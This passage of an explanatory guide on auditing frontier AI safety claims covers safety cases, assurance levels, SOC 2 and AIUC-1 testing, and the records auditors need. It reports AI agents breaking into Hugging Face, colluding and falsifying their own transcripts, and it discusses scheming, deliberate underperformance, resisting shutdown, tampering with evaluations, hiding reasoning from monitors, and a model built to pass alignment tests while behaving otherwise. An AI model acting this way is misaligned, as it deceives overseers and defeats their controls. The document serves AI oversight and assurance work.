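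A safety case also has to fit the decision it is meant to inform. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, where managers are deciding whether to fund further work. The claim in the case is only that RobotCorp could make a convincing argument for release once it has built certain controls and collected the evidence, so the case is not proof that the agent is ready for use.

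### How reviewers find faults in a safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders examined the safety case, working about a day a week for three months. Unlike METR in its October review of Anthropic, they had little contact with the developer and worked from published material.

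Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the top claim and found it incomplete. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers found these gaps in the property, the configuration and the conditions of use before they assessed any test result.

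The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the case's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth. They pointed to the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release sent out four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, and one counterexample is enough to weaken the premise.

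The reviewers assessed whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in actual use, partly because DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are organised arguments that the safety case fails, one each on its reliance on tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of evidence about DeepMind's processes and organisation.

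Barrett and colleagues also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The case depends on DeepMind's models lacking certain abilities, but the company is working to improve some of them because they make its products more useful, so the argument is likely to expire. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a release decision, though they did not know whether DeepMind had used it for one, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field. They could make these criticisms because DeepMind had published its reasoning in unusual detail.

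### True findings that mislead

A claim can pass every check and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is why they want audits to cover the whole company. They describe four forms of the error, each of which could occur in an audit of the filter.

The auditor may leave riskier systems unexamined. Developers have many systems besides the public assistant, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. The public assistant's filter may not cover any of them.

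Even for the public assistant, a correct result can stop applying when the configuration changes. The developer may give the same model a web browser, relax the filter, or send some users to a different model at busy times. Readers can see from the claim's list of versions and settings what the result applied to, but detecting a change takes technical checks.

Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. Even if the assistant refuses to plan an attack and the filter catches anyone who asks for one, an attacker could spread the work over a dozen conversations that each look innocent. Agents add to the problem because they take many connected actions over long periods. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

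Finally, the weakest point may lie outside what the audit covers. An audit of the filter would not examine the security of the company's servers. If thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they can run it on their own computers without the filter. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

Each element that makes a safety claim easier to check also narrows it. Brundage and colleagues want reports to list the assumptions under which the audited part represents the company. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor engaged on one part should consider whether the company has more significant activities with worse results that it isn't reporting. Lawmakers, like auditors, can set too narrow a scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's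 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Claims with no accepted criterion

An auditor cannot check the claim "the model is aligned" because it does not specify a behaviour, a limit or an event that would refute it. People also disagree about what a model should be aligned with, and Verma and colleagues list conflicting principles among the obstacles to auditing AI.

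*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a formal proof that if a model can recognise a test, a limited number of interactions cannot establish whether it is aligned. To demonstrate this, the researchers built a version of the open model Llama-3 that looked the same as an aligned model in standard tests but followed a different policy elsewhere. They conclude that auditors need access to a model's inner workings. But they designed their model to behave this way, so the demonstration shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

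*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) objects more narrowly to tests that use a fixed set of prewritten answers. A deployed model writes its own answers, so these tests cannot show how often it would ask for clarification or how it would weigh one principle against another. An auditor can address much of this objection by letting the model respond freely over several turns.

Others think auditors should start now. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* argues that they can work effectively before accepted standards exist if they use a structured, risk-based approach. Its example is a fictional app that assesses loan applicants. This is an easier case because a lender can compare the app's predictions with who repaid. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives assessors a rubric for grading how a team built a system and how well it turned out. A rubric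 makes assessors more consistent, but someone still has to decide what an aligned model would do.

A developer can avoid that decision by naming particular behaviours instead of using the word. The "alignment audits" in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cover four, including resisting shutdown and tampering with an evaluation that decides whether the model stays in use. Another AI model, acting as the auditor, tests for each behaviour twenty times across several invented scenarios, and a model scores the results from 1 to 10. The report says this measures only how often a model takes an opportunity to weaken a control over itself. To cause real harm, the model would also need to be able to defeat real controls, have a similar opportunity in actual use, and behave the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

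An outside auditor could verify a claim about those four behaviours. ISAE 3000 allows an audit of one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, and the auditor must warn, if necessary, that the result does not cover the rest. The auditor would have to name the four behaviours in the conclusion and leave out the word "aligned".

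## Choosing the level of assurance and wording the conclusion

Two auditors can judge the same claim against the same criterion but do very different amounts of work. One might spend three weeks and rely mostly on what the developer's staff say, while the other spends six months sampling records and repeating tests. The developer and the auditor therefore agree on a level of assurance before the work begins, and the auditor words the conclusion so that readers can tell how much work supports it.

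### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. One is reasonable assurance, the level used in a yearly audit of a company's accounts. It requires enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The auditor studies how the company produces its figures, tests the controls over them, compares samples with original documents, and asks outsiders such as banks to confirm balances. This gives high but not absolute confidence, because auditors see only samples and people can forge documents.

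For limited assurance, an auditor mostly questions staff and looks for inconsistent figures, investigating further only where something seems wrong. ISAE 3000 allows this lighter work if it still gives readers a meaningful degree of confidence.

The wording of the conclusion depends on the level of assurance. After reasonable assurance work, the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the reported miss rate is correct in all material respects". An error is material if it is large enough to affect a reader's decision. After limited assurance work, the auditor writes that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest that the rate is materially wrong. This negative wording describes the auditor's search rather than the miss rate itself, so its value depends on how likely that search was to find a problem.

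Suppose that 20 of every 100 safety claims are false. If limited assurance work exposes half of the false claims, 90 claims get a clean report and 10 of those are false, or 1 in 9. If reasonable assurance work exposes nine in ten of the false claims, 82 claims get a clean report and 2 of those are false, or 1 in 41. These figures are invented. The standards set no such percentages, and AI auditing is too new for anyone to estimate them well.

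### SOC 2 reports and technical testing

Many business customers already ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives reasonable assurance about the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six to twelve months.

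The developer of the invented misuse filter might list this control: "The filter screens every conversation, and a reviewer examines each flag within a day." For a type 1 report dated 31 March, the accountant would read the settings and the written procedure and judge whether they suit their purpose. For a type 2 report on January to June, the accountant would also sample flags from those months and check that a reviewer had examined each one within a day. Neither process would find the 20 harmful conversations that the filter missed in a month, because they produced no flags.

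A SOC 2 report can give a customer reasonable assurance about the filter's controls and no assurance about its miss rate. The profession's vocabulary makes this easy to overlook. Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes SOC reports as assurance that controls are "suitably designed and operating effectively". In practice, "operating effectively" means that people and software carried out the control consistently enough to meet the criteria, and the SOC 2 criteria set no limit on missed requests for help with cyberattacks. The AICPA is updating the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

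A new service from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, adds technical tests. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The service is still a pilot. According to *Journal of Accountancy*, the full launch is expected in early 2027.

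The AIUC-1 half supplies the evidence of effectiveness that SOC 2 lacks. Testers put an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). KPMG (2026) reports that one of its own agents, which interviews staff to collect their expertise, went through more than 900 tests. Some checked whether the agent made things up, and others checked whether it followed hostile instructions inserted into its input.

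However, a count of tests does not give a miss rate, and the supplier decides which of its agents to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a process of about four to eight weeks in which AIUC's staff look for gaps and then help the supplier close them. This probably makes the agent safer, but it also means AIUC later tests safeguards it helped to improve. According to CFO Dive, KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli called AIUC's certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it gives no immunity from risk.

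### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The lowest, AAL-1, takes its name from accountants' limited assurance. The highest, AAL-4, borrows from arms control verification, where each side assumes the other may cheat. In the table, "accredited" means that an authority has formally recognised the auditor as competent and impartial.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
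|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several model versions, with and without filters; a few internal documents | Deeper access to key systems; sample logs, safety cases, incident records, interviews across departments | All models, training data and safety decisions; authority to examine anything | Tamper-evident records across the computing infrastructure; inspections at short notice |
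| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps; basic failures of safeguards | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; practice that departs from policy | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from documents; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply | Wholly new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
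| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | One or more accredited organisations, with specialists where necessary | Several accredited auditors whom the developer does not pay, under an oversight body | Accredited lead auditors and specialists, probably with government involvement |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
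| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They suggest choosing a level by weighing the cost of the audit against the harm a wrong conclusion could do, and going higher where a company has strong reasons to cut corners. A clinic that wants an assistant to draft appointment letters might accept AAL-1 for the filter, while a government that depends on the filter to stop criminals from getting help attacking power stations should want a higher level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all the most capable AI, and want the leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon.

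### Ruling out error and ruling out deception

The biggest step on the scale is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 look for unintentional errors. They may come across fraud, but they plan their work assuming that the company is not actively deceiving them. From AAL-3 upwards, auditors also look for deliberate deception by the company.

Doing more of the same work is not enough to cross that line. Suppose the invented developer's reviewers ignored 100 of the month's 5,000 flags. An auditor who draws 100 flags at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one ignored flag (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and about a 98% chance with 200. But if staff delete the records of those 100 ignored flags before the auditor draws the sample, the chance is zero for any sample size.

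The auditor then needs evidence that the company cannot secretly alter. At AAL-3, this evidence comes from years of automated monitoring, a right to examine any system, and an account of computing use that would expose a large undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues accept that, when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to take every chance to cheat would still not rely on AAL-3. AAL-4 auditors therefore account for possible tampering with the monitoring. They would use several teams that share no tools or staff, rewards for whistleblowers, and hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running.

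### Placing real audits on the scale

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. (Three of the paper's authors worked at METR.) Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October.

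METR listed ten assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide certain dangerous abilities. Another was that METR could get the model to perform roughly as well as Anthropic's own staff had. Accountants call such formal statements representations, and AAL-1 auditors rely on them heavily. METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

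The checklist did expose one error. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave signs of bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where monitors would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction still depended on Anthropic investigating honestly and reporting what it found. Anthropic also explained how it had estimated the increase in training scale between models, but METR wrote that it could not directly verify the estimates.

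METR stated its conclusion positively, agreeing that the risk was low. An accountant who had relied as heavily on the company's answers as METR did would more likely have written that nothing had come to light to suggest a higher risk. A reader who sees only METR's headline could think it checked more than it did. The full review corrects this impression, because METR graded the reasoning and evidence behind each major claim and described its process in an appendix.

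The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 has turned out roughly half right. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) also reports that a researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and that current models would therefore find such an attack very hard.

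Access of this kind is typical of AAL-2 or higher. A full AAL-2 audit also requires an accredited auditor, who must repeat a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and compare written policy with actual decisions. In January, Brundage and colleagues were still asking for someone to set up an accreditation programme.

AAL-3 now looks unlikely by early 2027, a date the paper made conditional on prompt and significant investment. Anthropic still withholds a few categories of information even from the METR team with near-employee access. METR's relatively lightweight October review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment belongs at AAL-1 or just below. An AIUC-1 certificate is also closest to AAL-1 in length and scope, although its quarterly retesting goes further than that level requires.

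### Two conclusions about the same filter

Suppose that nearly all the requests the invented filter misses are disguised, for example as homework for a security course. An auditor at AAL-1 has three weeks and uses a standard set of test requests. The conclusion might read:

> "From 3 to 21 March, we sent filter 7 a standard set of 200 requests for help with cyberattacks, and it missed one. All the requests were in English, and few were disguised. We relied on the developer's statement that users had the same filter and settings. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the filter misses more than 1 in 100 requests of this kind."

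An auditor at AAL-2 has time to write harder tests and look at the records:

> "From 1 to 31 March, we sent 1,000 harmful conversations, including disguised requests, through the public website and app in every supported language. The filter missed 204. The developer's records show that users had filter 7 with model 4.2 and a flagging score of 0.8 all month, and we assumed these records were genuine. We repeated a sample of the developer's tests and got the same results. In our opinion, the claim that the filter misses at most 1 in 100 is false."

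Both auditors' conclusions about the filter are true. The developer's claim covers disguised requests, which the AAL-1 auditor barely tested, so the words "of this kind" are essential. If the developer drops them from its advertising, customers will believe that an auditor supported the whole claim. That is a good reason to put the main limits in the conclusion itself, where they are harder to leave out than in an appendix.

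The conclusion should also identify exactly what the auditor examined. When Anthropic revised its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. METR promised another update if changes in the final public text affected its opinion.

### Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and refused access

An auditor whose evidence supports the claim without reservation gives an unqualified opinion. If a material problem affects only part of the claim, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. For instance, a better filter might meet its limit all month except on 12 and 13 March, when conversations on the phone app bypassed it. The auditor would write that the claim is correct except for the app's conversations on those two days. If the problem is so large or widespread that the claim as a whole is wrong, as with the 204 missed conversations,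 the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence to form any opinion issues a disclaimer.

A developer's refusal to give access can lead the auditor to disclaim an opinion. If the developer will not show which filter version ran in March, for example, the auditor should ask why and then look for other evidence, such as whether the same test conversation gets the same score every week. If the gap remains, the auditor qualifies the opinion when the gap could affect only part of the claim, and disclaims or withdraws when it could undermine the whole claim.

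Brundage and colleagues want a harsher response when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They want the auditor to make an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the company. They cite the international auditing standard ISA 705 and its American counterpart AS 3105 as precedents, but neither goes quite that far. Under both, missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and an adverse opinion requires evidence that something is wrong.

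The harsher rule would remove an incentive to withhold records. A developer that expects to fail would prefer a disclaimer to an adverse opinion, and under the accountants' rules, withholding records makes a disclaimer more likely. But some refusals are legitimate, because privacy law or export controls can prevent a company from sharing data with certain people. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over refusals to independent mediators for a quick decision. In either case, the auditor can name the missing record and give the developer's reason, so that an insurer or a customer can judge the refusal.

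### Whether AAL-1 deserves the word "audit"

Accountants call their work on a company's accounts a "review" when it gives limited assurance and an "audit" only when it gives reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Calling AAL-1 an audit anyway encourages people to trust it too much. The public believes that even proper financial audits guarantee the absence of fraud, though auditors promise much less, a mismatch the paper calls an "expectations gap".

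Desai warns that when major risks fall outside an assessment, customers may mistake its limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. But the market for SOC reports gives some reason for concern. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the arrival of technology vendors there has brought promises of "fast and easy" reports. Buyers who can't tell a thorough audit from a quick one have little reason to pay for the thorough one.

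One argument for AAL-1 is that the alternative is often no outside check at all. Ten weeks of questions from METR led to the correction of a statement about training that Anthropic's own staff had got wrong. Making AAL-2 the minimum would raise the price to about $1 million, and Desai shares the concern that smaller developers can't afford some forms of assurance.

The objection is therefore stronger against the word "audit" than against the work itself. METR calls its own documents reviews, and other organisations could do the same at AAL-1 without losing anything of value. Printing the level on the report would help specialists, but a hospital manager who reads "AAL-1 audit" cannot tell whether 1 is the best grade or the worst. The companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors are under little pressure to be more precise. As Desai points out, the agreement does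 not define who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

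## Records and access a developer must provide

An auditor can reach the agreed level of assurance only if the developer kept the right records before the audit began, because staff cannot recreate many of them later. Verma and colleagues list incomplete documentation and weak logging among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI. Developers tend to see documentation as slow and optional because they often work on several projects at once, and the rules on what to document are vaguer than in healthcare.

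### The records, one by one

To check the claim about March in the invented misuse filter example, an auditor would first ask for a version history, which lists every model and filter that users had and when each went live. Without it, the auditor cannot tell which filter users had, and might test filter 7 thoroughly without ever learning that filter 6 was still screening the phone app until 9 March.

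Developers should keep a history of settings as well as versions, because changing a setting can alter how a filter behaves without changing its version. Suppose an engineer raised the flagging threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 on 12 March and lowered it again three days later. The version history would show filter 7 all month. Without a log of threshold changes, an auditor could not tell whether users had the same protection throughout. The log should also give the reason for each change, so that auditors can distinguish safety decisions, such as raising the threshold after a test showed that this removed only false alarms, from workload decisions, such as raising it because reviewers had fallen behind.

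The log of inputs and flags should include every conversation and its score, even when the filter let the conversation through. If the developer keeps only flagged conversations, an auditor cannot check what the filter missed. Harmful conversations are too rare among the unflagged ones to find by reading at random, but the scores narrow the search. Suppose 10,000 unflagged conversations scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and 15 of the 20 harmful requests the filter missed are among them. An auditor who reads a random 2,000 of the 10,000 can expect to find three. This search will not find well-disguised requests, which may score close to zero.

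A case record for each flag lists the reviewer's name, the times, the decision and anything the developer did to the account, so an auditor can check whether anyone acted. The times matter as much as the decisions because if 400 flags closed within one minute, a script probably closed them.

Test plans and records of failed tests show how many attempts came before a success. A filter with only a 5% chance of passing a given test has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the developer provides only the passing result, the auditor cannot tell whether the filter passed by chance. A dated test plan also shows which result the developer intended to rely on before anyone knew the outcomes.

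The record of the release decision should name the people who approved filter 7, the evidence they had, and any objections. Without this record, an auditor cannot find out whether the person with authority to stop the release knew about the failed tests.

An exceptions register lists the accounts, routes and periods for which the filter was off or weaker, so auditors can see whom it did not protect against. Some exceptions are legitimate, such as an unfiltered copy for security researchers, but they can grow to cover many people. Anthropic's contractors had conversations without biological weapons classifiers for eleven months, and The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

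Finally, an incident log records failures and near misses, their causes and the repairs. Without it, the auditor cannot tell whether a fault is new or has returned after an earlier repair.

### Why the auditor needs the complete set

The auditor needs access to every flag from the audit period, so that they can draw a random sample and use it to estimate how staff handled the whole set. Suppose a system raised 5,000 flags in March and the developer gave the auditor 200 well-documented ones, each of which a reviewer had handled within an hour. The auditor could not infer from those how staff handled the other 4,800. Even a developer with no wish to mislead will tend to pick cases that are easy to find and explain, and those are usually the ones that staff handled properly.

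A list can look complete and still have gaps, so the auditor compares it with a second record not derived from it. Tracing entries from the filter's log to case records reveals flags that nobody handled, but not conversations that bypassed the filter. To find those, the auditor takes a random sample of conversations from the records of the web servers that received them and looks for each one in the filter's log. If 1 in 100 conversations bypassed the filter, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

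### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an outside investigation can depend on who selects the records. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

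The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to one another, which contained 1.2 million entries. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. This was a sensible way to find relevant material, but the investigators couldn't tell how much they were missing.

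The investigators discovered that their transcripts were incomplete by checking them against the messages. On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of activity.

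For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message store. Some overlapped with the earlier set. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more to an agent in the set. METR concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the messaging activity.

The fuller records changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified entries in some of their own transcripts. They estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained such entries, though all the ones they found were small and obvious. METR had earlier offered to publish using only the smaller set of records and to state its limits, and OpenAI had at first accepted. If OpenAI had kept to that plan, the published account would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

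METR could establish from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. It could also put the main events in order and identify the models involved, one of which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, so METR could not question it or test what it would do under other instructions.

Other gaps came from the terms of access. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. It relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI made the copy of the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the servers that held them. METR thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out. Tamper-evident logs are meant to remove this doubt. The agreed scope also excluded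 whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound, so the report is not an audit of either.

The investigators had nearly all the records, but many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), so they left most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. This OpenAI model had also supplied about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The AI readers made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR was not confident that it would have noticed if the AI readers had lied. The investigators also needed OpenAI to switch off cybersecurity filters that were obstructing their analysis and to raise the limit on how much text they could process, which increased tenfold between the first and last visits. An agreement that grants an auditor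 "all relevant logs" should therefore also cover the time and computing power needed to read them.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Records cover what has already happened. To find out what the system would do with a new request, an auditor needs access to the system itself. There are three levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it can settle | A claim it cannot settle |
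|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, as a user would | The assistant refuses these 1,000 test requests | The filter flagged them |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the filter's score, or switch the filter off | The filter flagged them, and the model alone would have answered | A retrained copy of the model would still refuse |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's weights | A copy retrained on these 500 examples still refuses the test requests | Users had this model throughout March |

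Black-box access can be too limited to verify even a simple claim about a filter. If the assistant refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the filter blocked it or the model declined by itself. If the filter silently flags conversations for later review, the auditor sees an ordinary answer and may wrongly record that the filter missed the conversation. Access to the filter's scores would resolve both problems. Even full access to the model cannot show which version users had on a given past date, so the auditor also needs the developer's records.

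Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, most audits of leading models relied on black-box access, which means sending requests and reading the answers. They argued that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, because auditors can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a request push the model towards a harmful answer. Auditors can also study the model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also called for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. They said auditors should disclose what access they had, since a clean result from a black-box test is weaker evidence of safety than one from a test with deeper access.

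The argument is strongest for claims about what a model could be made to do, for example by a thief who copies it, and weaker for claims about what a model is inclined to do, because the tools for reading a model's internal workings are still crude. Anthropic, which has full access to its own models, used such tools on the models that broke into outside systems during its cybersecurity tests. The results only weakly suggested that one model's stated beliefs did not match its internal state. An outsider with the same access would probably have learned no more. Grey-box access and good logs are enough to measure the filter's miss rate, and demanding the model's weights would add risk without helping to measure it.

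Much of the access METR has described in 2025 and 2026 is outside-the-box. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR received written answers, interviews, and a draft critique of the report, written by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such a critique can show an auditor where staff already had doubts. When it reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the unredacted report and the internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

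Later in 2026, even reviewers of the same document had different levels of access, depending on the section. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal August risk report, while METR, which reviewed the section on automated research, also had extensive other data. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers therefore depend on auditors to state what they were shown.

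### Access to staff

When Jurkovic and colleagues judged whether Anthropic's argument held together, they found real weaknesses from one document. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo was therefore exaggerating when he told Krywko that a million documents are worth no more to an auditor than none. But an auditor who has to establish what happened will soon find records that only the people who made them can explain.

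The OpenAI investigation supports Chiodo on this point. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together. The investigators could not have learned from the files alone that someone had selected the first transcripts with a list of search terms. In the filter example, a reviewer could explain in a minute why 400 flags closed at once, but an auditor with only the case records might work on it for a week and guess wrong.

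Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because a team can't audit a role it doesn't understand. For the filter, that would mean someone who has trained classifiers, someone who has investigated cyberattacks, and someone who has worked through a queue of flags. Few auditing organisations have all three. A small team can fill some gaps by hiring specialists for a few days, but it then relies on people who have seen little of the rest of the audit.

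If managers choose the interviewees and sit in the room, the auditor will hear the company's official account again. The auditor should choose people from a full staff list, talk to them alone, and include junior staff who do the daily work. Employees also need written permission to speak, since their contracts usually forbid them to share confidential information. Anthropic agreed to this for METR's investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Access to those transcripts matters because a developer that sets the dates also decides which earlier warnings the investigators can see.

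### Secrets, security, privacy and cost

Developers have four main objections to opening their records, and each has some force.

The most familiar objection to giving auditors access is that it could expose trade secrets. An auditor who works for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. But the objection is stronger against publishing evidence than against showing it to an auditor. For example, METR examined the evidence about AI research at Anthropic that the company later redacted. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the specialists they pay to attack their own networks.

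One of those terms is on-site reading, where the material never leaves the developer's premises. The investigators worked this way at OpenAI, and even their partial draft stayed there until OpenAI sent it on. On-site reading protects the developer well but makes the auditor's work worse. METR could not confirm some details because the investigators were off the premises when they wrote about them, and it did not rerun some of its earlier analyses on the full set of transcripts. An auditor who accepts on-site reading should insist on a return visit after the first draft, when the remaining questions are clear.

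Brundage and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to let only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The other auditors must then sign a conclusion that depends partly on evidence they have not seen. This is tolerable if those who saw the evidence can tell their colleagues whether it supports the claim, and how strongly, without revealing the details. Confidentiality terms should cover the secret but leave the auditor free to report that a record was missing or that a test failed.

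Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI systems to summarise or analyse material too sensitive for an auditor to see directly. METR's experience at OpenAI is a reason for caution. The AI systems it used to read agents' transcripts often adopted the agent's point of view, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR could correct that summary because it had access to the original, which an auditor given only the summary would lack.

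Security is a stronger objection to handing over material than trade secrecy when the material is dangerous in itself, like a full list of the requests that got past the filter. A second copy of a model's weights also gives thieves a second target. The developer can keep the list and the weights on its own machines and let the auditor run tests there. Secure enclaves can strengthen this arrangement. But a developer that hosts the work can see which records the auditor opens, and could alter others before the auditor reaches them. The auditor can limit this by copying the complete list of records, without their contents, on the first day.

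Protecting users' privacy requires a different remedy, because users are not party to the contract and did not expect an auditor to read their messages. The auditor seldom needs to know who they are, so the developer can remove names and replace each account number with a code. Each code must stay the same across conversations so that the auditor can see when twelve innocent-looking requests came from one person planning an attack.

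The METR team used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models in six days, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. OpenAI's staff also had to answer questions and collect data during their own investigation. Few audits will involve an incident of that size. For a smaller developer, most of the expense comes from searching for unorganised records, and the developer can avoid much of that expense if its filter writes a usable log from the first day. Brundage and colleagues also propose keeping access proportionate to the audit's scope and level of assurance.

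### How long to keep records

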